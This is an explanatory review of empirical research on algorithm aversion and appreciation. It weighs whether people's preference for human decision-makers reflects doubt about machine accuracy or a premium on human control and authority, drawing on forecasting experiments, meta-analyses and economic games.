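# Do people prefer human authority over better machine decisions? The empirical evidence

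## Two explanations for preferring a human, and how to tell them apart

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. In this field, an algorithm is any set of instructions that turns information into a prediction or a decision, from a three-term formula to a large AI system. According to National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*, patients often want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even when an AI system identifies cancers in medical images more accurately than doctors do, because they feel that a medical decision requires someone to understand their particular circumstances.

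*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes a "softer" form of algorithm aversion, in which people prefer the human in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. Psychologists call the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person.

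There are two broad explanations for the patient's choice. She may doubt that the machine is as accurate as she has heard, either in general or in a case like hers. Or she may accept that it is more accurate and still want a human to decide, because that matters to her in itself. Doubt should fade as machines improve and build up a record that people can inspect. A wish for human authority could persist even if machines were perfect, though people might still give it up for a large enough gain.

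### How often the machine is better

Evidence that simple rules can match experts goes back to the 1950s. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies comparing trained clinicians' forecasts with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every comparison. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in a meta-analysis. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The clinicians' training and experience made no measurable difference to the gap, and the formulas' lead was larger when the evidence included an interview.

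Nearly half of those comparisons were ties, and a person who prefers the human in a tie loses no accuracy. In medicine, only a few studies had directly compared simple diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment by the mid-2010s, and they seldom found the rules superior. The method that cleared more patients as healthy generally also missed more disease, so the choice depended on whether it was worse to miss disease or to flag healthy patients.

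In hurricane forecasting, the machine is now well ahead on at least one measure. In *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry, the hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10, reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Through the first week of September 2026, Google DeepMind's AI model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It had also beaten them at most lead times the year before. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), such forecasts give an extra day of warning. The AI model predicted storms' strength only about as well as the center did, and both did worse than an older aid that combines several models and corrects their biases.

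Human forecasters still write the official forecast, partly because they adjust it gradually, while computer models can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because officials deciding on an evacuation need a stable forecast. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts changed sharply from run to run, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager who prefers the human forecast may be counting steadiness as part of performance. Performance has to include everything the decision is meant to achieve before we can interpret a preference for humans as a wish for human authority.

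### The choice as an inequality

Both explanations fit into one inequality. A person chooses the human when

believed human performance + premium > believed machine performance.

Believed performance is how well the person thinks a decision-maker will do, which may differ from what she has heard. The premium is how much performance she would give up to have the human decide, though researchers can also measure it in money. Doubt about the machine lowers the right side of the inequality, while wanting a human to decide raises the left side.

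Suppose a doctor reads a certain kind of scan correctly 80 times in 100, a machine does so 90 times in 100, and a patient who believes both figures chooses the doctor. When the hospital offers a machine that is correct 95 times in 100, she switches. Her first choice shows that her premium for a human is more than 10 points, and her switch shows that it is at most 15. Offering her machines that are correct between 90 and 95 times in 100 would narrow the range. If she had refused even a machine that was never wrong, her premium would be at least 20 points and might have no upper limit.

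The premium in the inequality need not be positive. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, surveyed consumers about decisions affecting their own welfare and varied which decision-maker was more accurate, faster or cheaper. People often preferred the algorithm, especially when it offered some advantage. In many everyday decisions, then, people either place no premium on humans or place one small enough for ordinary benefits to outweigh it.

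Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, gives the distinction a more formal shape, by extending an economic model of gender discrimination. An evaluator judges a piece of work whose true quality she cannot observe. She knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and she holds a prior belief about the average quality of such work, μ_H for humans and μ_A for algorithms. She also sees a noisy signal, s, of the quality of this particular piece. Finally, she may feel some distaste for work from either source, c_H or c_A, and she approves the work only if the quality she expects is at least as great as her distaste. With the bell-shaped distributions that the model assumes, the quality she expects is a weighted average of her prior belief and the signal:

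expected quality = w × μ + (1 − w) × s.

The weight w shrinks as the signal becomes more precise. Now give her two pieces of work with the same signal, one from a human and one from an algorithm. The human's total advantage in her eyes is

w × (μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H).

The μ terms represent doubt about the algorithm's ability, and the c terms represent the premium. As information about quality improves, w falls toward zero and so does the doubt, while the premium does not change. Researchers can therefore test which explanation holds by giving people increasingly good evidence about performance. If the preference for humans disappears, it came from beliefs, and if some of it remains however good the evidence, that remainder may be the premium.

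Antoniou then ran a preregistered online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions, some factual and some open to opinion, were correct. Participants were told that the answers came either from human economists or from AI chatbots. They did not systematically favor the humans, so there was no aversion to explain by either doubt about the chatbots' ability or dislike of them. People could have rated the chatbots as more able but liked them less, so that the two effects cancelled out, but the data showed no sign of this. Marking an answer right or wrong also gives nobody any power, so the experiment could detect a distaste for machine-made work but hardly a wish to keep humans in charge.

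### What the premium consists of

A person may choose a human over a better machine because she likes having a human or because she dislikes having a machine, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues for the first explanation. He proposes that the preference comes from biased evaluations of oneself and of other people, and that it appears more narrowly, where a person's identity is under threat. Researchers often describe the preference as a general aversion to algorithms, which should appear in every kind of decision.

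On this view, a keen home baker may turn down a bread machine without holding any opinion about machines in general. To illustrate how much people differ in their tolerance of algorithms, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018), who showed that consumers motivated by identity often resist automation. That finding fits Morewedge's account, but it does not rule out a general dislike of machines among other people.

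Biased evaluations also complicate the inequality. If a patient thinks her doctor is right 92 times in 100 when the true figure is 80, she will turn down a machine that is right 90 times, even if she would not give up any accuracy to have a human decide. Because her mistake is about the doctor, seeing the doctor's record might correct it, but more evidence of the machine's accuracy would not.

Any preference for a human that remains after such corrections can be a wish for different things. One is own control, which means making the decision oneself rather than leaving it to another person or a machine. Another is human authority, which means that a human, not necessarily oneself, makes the decision or has the final say. A third is collective self-rule, which means that a group governs itself, either directly or through representatives it has chosen.

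To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary whether the alternative decision-maker is a human or a machine. Suppose a driver picks the fastest route 80 times in 100. She would let a passenger choose the route only if the passenger were right at least 92 times, and a navigation system only if it were right at least 95 times. The 12 extra points she requires of the passenger reflect her preference for keeping control, and the 3 further points she requires of the machine reflect her preference for human authority. An experimenter who compared the driver only with the machine would have attributed all 15 points to resistance to machines. Laboratory games have measured what people will pay to keep a decision for themselves, even when the alternative is another person.

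Other situations can involve only one of these values. A patient under anesthetic has no control to keep, so any extra value she places on having a human surgeon must come from valuing human authority. A group can show that it values collective self-rule by rejecting a human too. If a town's residents refuse a machine as their administrator, and just as firmly refuse an equally competent human governor appointed by a foreign state, they want the office to answer to the town, not just to be held by a human.

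### Three traps in reading the evidence

People may not believe the performance figures they hear, which is easy to overlook. The patient in the invented case accepted the numbers. Imagine another patient who takes 12 points off any figure claimed for a machine. When she hears 90, she believes 78 and keeps the doctor, who scores 80. When she hears 95, she believes 83 and switches to the machine. She makes the same choices as the first patient but places no premium on having a human decide.

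Disbelief can be reasonable, since an average need not hold for a particular person. In the meta-analysis that National Law Review describes, people tended to prefer AI when they perceived it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personalization, and aversion appeared when either condition failed. Personalization is hard to place in the inequality because a patient may want it for two reasons. She may expect a doctor to notice something unusual about her, which is a forecast about accuracy in her own case and belongs with believed performance. She may also want another person to recognize her as an individual, which accuracy does not supply and which belongs in the premium. Asking people only whether personal attention matters will mix the two.

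Experience can also override a stated figure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Antoniou cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, though they still used it too little. The increase is good evidence that doubt was part of the explanation. The remaining shortfall could be a premium or doubt that the information didn't remove. To find out, an experimenter can ask participants how well they expect each decision-maker to do, reward them for accurate answers, and calculate the premium from those expectations rather than the official figures.

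People who choose the machine may still value having a human decide. Someone who takes the machine at 90 over the doctor at 80 has shown that her premium is at most 10 points, but it could be 9. Such choices set an upper limit on the premium, and the limit is loose whenever the machine's lead is large. If the algorithm in a study is far more accurate, and also faster and cheaper, almost everyone may choose it, and the study will reveal next to nothing about how much they valued a human. Small premiums show only when the two decision-makers perform about equally, or when the machine's advantage is slight. Likewise, growing use of AI does not by itself show that the wish for human authority is weakening, because the machines may just have improved enough to outweigh it.

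The remaining trap is to mistake revocable delegation, in which people hand over a decision but can take it back, for giving up authority. A driver who follows a navigation system can ignore it at the next junction. The National Hurricane Center uses computer models but keeps the final say over its forecast. Neither has given up authority, so neither case can show how much they would want in return for doing so. To learn that, researchers have to study decisions that people cannot reverse, or ask what people would accept in exchange for the power to reverse them.

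The opposite mistake is also possible, because people who refuse to hand over a decision permanently may just be prudent. Suppose the human is right 80 times in 100 and the machine 90 times, but there is a one in five chance that the machine will later deteriorate and be right only 40 times. A permanent handover then yields an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 correct decisions in 100, no better than the human. If people can return to the human once the machine deteriorates, the average rises to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88. Someone who places no value on human authority would therefore still want the power to take the decision back, because it adds 8 correct decisions in 100. A survey in which most people insist on an off switch is compatible with either explanation, unless it also establishes what they would want if they were certain the machine would stay reliable.

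### The wish to keep humanity's destiny in human hands

Two well-known works on the long-term future of AI depend on the same distinction. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the initial goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should be to work out and carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One of his motives was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and he counted it in the plan's favor that humanity would never hand that destiny to an "external god", even a humane one, though he would accept such a god over extinction. (He also remarked that the essay was already obsolete.) Nick Bostrom, who discusses the plan in *Superintelligence* (2014), considers a case that leaves no doubt about the machine, in which a perfectly benevolent superintelligence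 manages every detail of human life. He suggests that people might still resent the loss of autonomy and prefer to make their own way, even if they sometimes fumble. That preference is a premium, largely on collective self-rule. Surveys and experiments can show how many people share it and what they would give up for it, but not whether it is right. On Yudkowsky's account, they may not even capture what people want in the sense that matters to him, because a poll records the answers people give now, and his plan depends on the answers they would give if they knew more.

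## Forecasting experiments in which people reject a better model

Forecasts are useful for testing the premium because outcomes show which forecast was right. An experimenter can build a statistical model, measure how much more accurate it is than the participants, and pay them for accuracy, so that anyone who rejects the model loses money. The best-known experiments of this kind are the five that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, in the paper that named algorithm aversion.

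### Watching the model make mistakes

In the first experiment, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read short profiles of applicants, who were real past students, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. The profiles included details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. The ranking combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the student's first employer and career success two years later. Participants learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of hundreds of past students, and that it used the same information they would see.

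The experimenters randomly divided people into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the right answers. A third group did both, so its members could compare their own record with the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then faced ten forecasts that each paid a dollar if they fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

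The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own would have earned $1.38. Each hit was worth a dollar, so the model hit the target about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%.

Most people who knew nothing about the model's record chose it. Those who had watched it perform were much less likely to, and across the five experiments they mostly bet on the human. This included people who had watched both forecasters, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. Even when the authors counted only those who had seen the model win, the group chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. (In one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference was small enough to be chance.)

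Two of the experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used an easier task: ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Watching the model forecast still made people less willing to bet on it, though the effect was weaker than in the admissions task. The same effect appeared in another experiment, in which 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, so attachment to one's own forecasts cannot be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, since people bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, although this comparison is between two separate experiments.

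### Why errors cost the model more

People rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale. In the admissions task, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Average confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had practiced. This smaller drop could be due to chance, even though people's errors were larger than the model's.

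One reason may be that people expected too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, the control group thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17 right. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model estimated 15 for it, and people who had practiced forecasting estimated 8 for themselves. Both estimates were about half the control group's, so the model's fell further largely because it started higher. In the smaller airline experiment, however, people who had watched the model said on average that it had done about as well as they expected.

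Beliefs about learning may also have helped participants stay confident in the human forecaster after seeing errors. Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, while the model was better at weighing information consistently. An error is a weaker guide to the next forecast if the forecaster learns from it. That reasoning is sensible in general but didn't help in these experiments, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts or could learn from them.

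All of this reflects doubt about the machine, and the statistical analysis supports that reading. Lower confidence in the model explained a good part of the move away from it, but not all. In the admissions task, people who had watched both forecasters estimated that the model's forecasts would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth 37% of the time, and their own 32% of the time. A forecast that close earned them a dollar. A person who believed those two figures and still bet on herself would be accepting a 5-point lower chance of earning the dollar in order to use her own forecasts. But the figures are averages, and people gave their estimates after making the choice, so they do not show that any particular person reasoned this way. Most people who reported equal confidence in both forecasters bet on the human, which also hints at a small preference for human forecasts. The same pattern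 could arise, however, if the five-point confidence scale was too coarse to pick up small differences.

Any such premium had limits. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports a later series of experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported errors became smaller or the human's became larger. Dietvorst and colleagues had expected the aversion to disappear at some point, but the models in their own experiments were never accurate enough to reach it.

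### When people give the algorithm more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, using a different measure. Participants make an estimate, receive advice, and then make a second estimate. The measure is how far they move toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. She then receives advice that he weighs 163 and revises her guess to 152. Her weight on advice is (152 − 143) / (163 − 143) = 0.45. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it fully would give 1.

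In the first experiment, 202 people made this kind of guess, and all of them received the same advice of 163 pounds. This was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was one pound below the man's true weight. Participants who were told that the advice came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, while those who were told it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. The person in the example would have raised her guess only to 149 pounds if she had given the advice the lower weight.

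People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive or funny a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in decision-making, to guess the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

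The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had the control groups in the 2015 experiments, and they also preferred the model or were indifferent. In addition, Logg's participants compared an algorithm with other people, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. To test how much this mattered, Logg and colleagues used the airline task and let 403 people choose whose forecast would determine their bonus, without any information about past performance. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger.

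Expertise had a similar effect. Seventy national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their work, gave little weight to advice from any source. Discounting the algorithm's advice made them less accurate than members of the public who had received the same advice.

Algorithm appreciation is a weaker finding than it may sound. People who adjust their estimates toward an algorithm's still choose the final number, so the weight they give its advice doesn't show whether they would let it decide. The label on the advice may also have changed how good people thought it was. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of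 1, abandoning their own estimate entirely. They gave weights of 0.24 and 0.34. By that standard, they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's, even though they gave it more weight.

### Uncertain tasks and subjective ones

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different reason for rejecting good models in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

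This can lead someone to prefer a worse forecaster. Suppose an error bothers her in proportion to its square root. A model that always misses by 9 then bothers her by √9 = 3. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 20 the other half has a larger average error, 10, but bothers her by only ½ × √20, or about 2.2. She accepts both averages and doesn't care whether the forecaster is human, but she prefers the human because he offers a chance of a perfect forecast.

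Participants behaved this way even when choosing only between models. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, they paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. When the experiments made outcomes less predictable, every forecaster's chance of being exactly right fell, including the algorithm's, yet people became more likely to rely on their own predictions. They did so even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

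This account doesn't fit some of the earlier evidence well. In the larger airline experiment of 2015, every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, yet people who had seen the model perform still avoided it more than those who had not. One of the admissions experiments varied the payment rule. People who earned a dollar for forecasting within 20 percentiles, and so had little need for a perfect forecast, chose the model less often than people who had to be more precise. The easier-looking target had made them more confident in their own forecasts. A preference for perfect forecasts may therefore explain part of the aversion in highly uncertain tasks, and overconfidence may explain more of it in other tasks.

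People may also compare the machine with a target instead of with the human. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. They kept to their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would beat them. Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask only whether the algorithm is good enough to replace it. If so, people can prefer their own forecasts even after learning that the machine is better, and drop that preference once the machine reaches the target, without ever valuing human judgment for its own sake.

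Other tasks have no agreed correct answer. Dietvorst and Bartels report that Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found consumers generally hesitant to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Logg and colleagues cite older studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Yet Logg's own participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than other people's when predicting romantic attraction, which is also subjective. This may be because they were predicting someone else's reaction, which has a right answer, whereas a person choosing a joke for herself is the judge of whether it is funny. Without an independent standard, it is also hard to say that the algorithm performs at least as well as a person, so rejecting it may not count as algorithm aversion.

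### Pooling the studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the meta-analysis that National Law Review describes, tried to explain such conflicting results with one rule. According to MIT Sloan, Jackson Lu of MIT and his colleagues gathered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting, and coders rated how capable people would think the AI was in that setting and how much the task called for personalization. The studies covered medicine, hiring, driving, news writing and restaurant service as well as forecasting, and they included both the 2015 experiments and Logg's.

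The results are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A positive d here means that people preferred AI. After the authors removed eight outliers, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these averages:

| | Little need for personalization | Greater need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
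| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Only the upper left average favors AI, and the pattern held when the lower-quality studies were excluded. A rough average of the four groups, weighted by number of samples, is about −0.2, a slight preference for humans.

The upper right cell matters most for the premium, because there people preferred humans although the AI seemed more capable. However, that result rests on only 14 samples, and coders rated the AI's capability and may have judged it differently from the participants. A wish for personalization is also not always a premium. Results vary a good deal around the averages, too. Even in the upper left cell, most new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a preference for humans.

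The supplement offers one check on the idea that subjective tasks are special. Coders also rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each setting involved. Neither rating significantly predicted when people would prefer AI, whether paired with one of the original dimensions or with the other rating. Emotional tasks are not the same as subjective ones, but these results don't show a simple divide between logical and emotional tasks.

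A separate meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) covered two decades of consumer research, with 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, and found an average d of −0.21. They found that responses varied with the domain and with what researchers called the AI, and they argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often a product of how researchers study it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people and also found that acceptance depended on the AI's capability, as well as on its role, the scope of its expertise and how humanlike it was. An average near −0.2 is therefore a weak guide to any single decision, because it depends heavily on which tasks and machines researchers chose to test.

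### Giving people a small say

If people reject the model because they want some control, giving them a little should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* with a new task, predicting American high school students' scores on a standardized mathematics test. Participants learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could then use its forecasts or their own for 20 students, with a bonus for accuracy.

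In the laboratory, some people could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, some could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could overrule 10 of the 20 completely. A larger online experiment varied how much people could adjust the forecasts. In a further experiment, some people could use the model's forecasts and others could use an earlier participant's, and both groups were told the same average error. The table shows how many people chose the offered forecasts over their own.

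| Forecasts on offer | No changes possible | Some changes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model, in the laboratory | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (overrule 10 of 20) |
| Model, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Model, in the comparison with a person | 46% | 69% (by up to 5 percentiles) |
| Another participant, in the same comparison | 21% | 41% (by up to 5 percentiles) |

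The jump in acceptance may mean that people want a say in the result for its own sake, or that they want to step in when the model makes a large error. The second motive depends on a belief about performance, since a person who expects to catch the model's worst mistakes expects the two together to do better than the model alone.

The size of the permitted adjustment helps to separate them. Someone who wants to fix large errors should care a great deal whether she can move a forecast by 10 percentiles or only by 2. The forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so a limit of 2 could reduce the average error to 15.5 at best, and only if every adjustment went in the right direction. Yet cutting the limit from 10 to 2 lowered acceptance by just 3 percentage points, a difference well within chance. People who could move forecasts by 2 percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average. In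 the laboratory, people also found the power to overrule half the forecasts completely no more attractive than the power to adjust all of them slightly, even though overruling is better suited to correcting a few terrible forecasts.

This favors the wish for a say, though it does not rule out the other motive. People may overestimate what a small correction can do, and the experiments did not include limits below 2 percentiles or above 10. Having a say also seems to change what people believe about the model. In a two-round experiment with 818 people, those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round later rated it as more accurate, relative to themselves, than did those who had to use its forecasts unchanged. For the second round, 30% of the first group chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of the second group. A fixed desire for control would not fade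 after one round. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had no feedback on how poor those might be.

The bottom two rows of the table come close to the test that the driver and her passenger called for, in which the alternative is sometimes a person and sometimes a machine. Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised acceptance about as much when the forecasts came from a person as when they came from the model, so their wish to control the forecasts themselves had little to do with machines. When no changes were possible, they handed their forecasts to the model more than twice as often as to another person with the same stated error. If they had preferred human authority in this task, they should have chosen the person more often, although the person was an amateur and some participants may have doubted that he was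 as good as the model.

People also wanted only a little control. Those who accepted the model with a 2-percentile limit could barely change the result.

### What the adjustments cost

Adjusting a good model usually makes its forecasts less accurate, but they can still be better than people's own. In the second round of the two-round experiment, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who adjusted the model without limits missed by 20.3, those who used the model alone by 18.2, and those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles by 17.9. People had chosen their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but allowing limited adjustments did not visibly reduce accuracy and kept many people from relying on their own forecasts, which were the least accurate.

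Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed that benefit by making the human and the machine equally accurate. They had 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them university students, forecast the same mathematics scores. Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose whether to receive estimates from the statistical model or from another person, knowing that each missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two estimates for each student differed by at most 2 percentiles. One group had to submit the chosen estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

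Participants who could not adjust the estimates chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often. Participants could adjust the human's estimates too, so wanting control for themselves should not, on its own, have made them favor the algorithm more. The increase may reflect a slight unease about leaving a machine unsupervised. But even without supervision, most people preferred the machine to an equally accurate human, so any preference for human authority was either too weak to show or outweighed by something else about the algorithm. Participants also ended the experiment more confident in the algorithm's estimates than in the human's, which suggests that many had not fully accepted that the two were equally accurate.

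Participants who could adjust the model's estimates changed 63% of them. Their final forecasts missed by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could change nothing. The increase in error is small, about 3%, but it counts against using human oversight as quality control. These participants were also poor at catching large errors, even if that is why people want a say. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the better ones. When they changed an estimate, they moved the bad ones by 9.6 percentiles and the better ones by 11.3.

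The participants had little chance to do better because they saw only the information the model had used, received no feedback along the way, and were not experts in American schools. A supervisor who has information the model lacks may well improve its forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about forecasters with extra information.

At the end of the experiment, Sele and Chugunova asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and more than 30% of participants chose 100. Most of these participants had preferred the algorithm's estimates. Sele and Chugunova suggest that participants either did not realize that monitoring reduced accuracy or were willing to lose some accuracy to keep monitoring. Only the second explanation would mean that they valued human oversight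 over greater accuracy. To find out which was true, an experimenter would have to tell people how much monitoring reduces accuracy before asking them again.

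## Laboratory games that put a price on the right to decide

People may keep a decision for themselves because they expect to decide better than anyone else would, or because they like being the one who decides. Economists call the first benefit the instrumental value of a decision right and the second its intrinsic value. The two are hard to measure separately because a different decision-maker usually produces different results. Economists have therefore designed games in which they know what each player stands to gain or lose by giving up a decision.

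### Valuing each option twice

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a game with two players, a principal and an agent. Whoever holds the decision right chooses a project and how much effort to put into it. Effort costs money but makes success more likely, and the two players may prefer different projects. The principal holds the right at first and states the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand it over. If his effort reaches that minimum, he decides, and otherwise she does. At the minimum, she is indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over, since she would rather keep it if he put in any less effort.

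Whether the principal keeps the decision or hands it over, her payoff is a gamble on whether the project succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the decision gives her a 50% chance of 190 points and a 50% chance of 90. She is willing to hand it over only if the agent works hard enough to succeed 75% of the time, giving her a 75% chance of 180 points and a 25% chance of 100. Later the experimenters show her the same two gambles without the agent or the decision right, and find the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. She would accept as little as 130 points for the first gamble and 150 for the second.

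As plain gambles, then, the second is worth 20 points more to her, yet in the game she treated the two as equal. Holding the decision right must have made up the difference:

premium = 150 − 130 = 20 points,

or about 15% of what the first gamble is worth to her. Her dislike of risk cannot explain the gap, because it affects her valuation of the plain gambles too. Nor can doubt about the agent's diligence, because the minimum she sets already fixes how hard he has to work.

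Bartling and colleagues found that people value the right to decide for its own sake. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) report in *Decision Rights* that the premium in that experiment was larger when more money was at stake and when the interests of the principal and the agent were more closely aligned. People have an instrumental reason to keep a decision from someone who wants something different, but the gambles already reflect that reason. The premium is therefore the value they place on deciding even when the other person would choose much the same thing.

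The experiment could not show why people valued the right to decide. A principal who keeps the decision also determines what the agent earns, so she may have paid to influence him or to stop him from influencing her. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate these motives.

### Betting on oneself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose between two bets. One paid $20 if they later answered a particular quiz question correctly, and the other paid $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly. The choice gave participants no influence over the partner, who never learned whether anyone had bet on him.

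People who overrate their own ability will bet on themselves too often even if they don't care about control. To account for this, the researchers showed participants each question for 15 seconds and asked them to estimate their own chance and their partner's chance of getting it right, before they knew that they would be betting (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2012, an earlier version of the paper). When they bet, they saw only these two estimates. A participant who gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 70% could expect to win an average of $12 by betting on herself and $14 by betting on him, so by her own estimates she gave up $2 if she bet on herself.

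Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with the 56.4% their stated beliefs would have implied if they had cared only about money. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the bets' expected earnings to depend on herself. In the 2012 version the gap was smaller, and overconfidence accounted for about two thirds of the extra bets people placed on themselves, so measuring the premium from the bets alone would have made it look about three times as large as it was.

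Participants also varied considerably around the average. More than 80% of those in the 2012 version behaved as if they had a fixed limit on what they would give up, but the most common limit was zero. Just over a quarter had a positive limit, and some gave up money to depend on their partner instead.

Another possible explanation is that people know more about themselves than about a stranger and dislike betting on unknown odds. To test this, Owens and colleagues (2012) gave some participants extra information about their partner: his score on a practice quiz, how confident he was, and how often earlier participants had answered the partner's question correctly. They found little sign that this reduced the premium, although Neri and Rommeswinkel describe the evidence as mixed.

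### A flaw in paying people for honest beliefs

To separate a premium from doubt, an experimenter needs to know what participants believe. Owens and colleagues used a common method that pays participants for honest answers. A participant states her chance of answering a question correctly, and a computer draws a percentage at random. If her stated chance is higher than the draw, she wins $20 for a correct answer. Otherwise, she gets a lottery ticket that wins $20 with the probability drawn. A participant who cares only about winning does best by stating her true belief.

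But the method makes her choose between depending on herself and depending on chance, so if she prefers to depend on herself, she can make that more likely by exaggerating her ability. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* measures this effect with a similar method. People reported beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones because they wanted control, and at least 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence was deliberate exaggeration.

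An error of that size can hide a premium. For example, a participant might privately give herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, but report 59% for herself and then bet on herself. Judged by her reported estimate, she chose the better bet. Judged by her private one, she gave up a 5-point higher chance of winning, worth $1. Owens and colleagues recognized that their method could understate the premium in this way. The same problem affects any study of algorithm aversion that rewards people for predicting their own accuracy, so some apparent overconfidence in those studies may be a wish for control.

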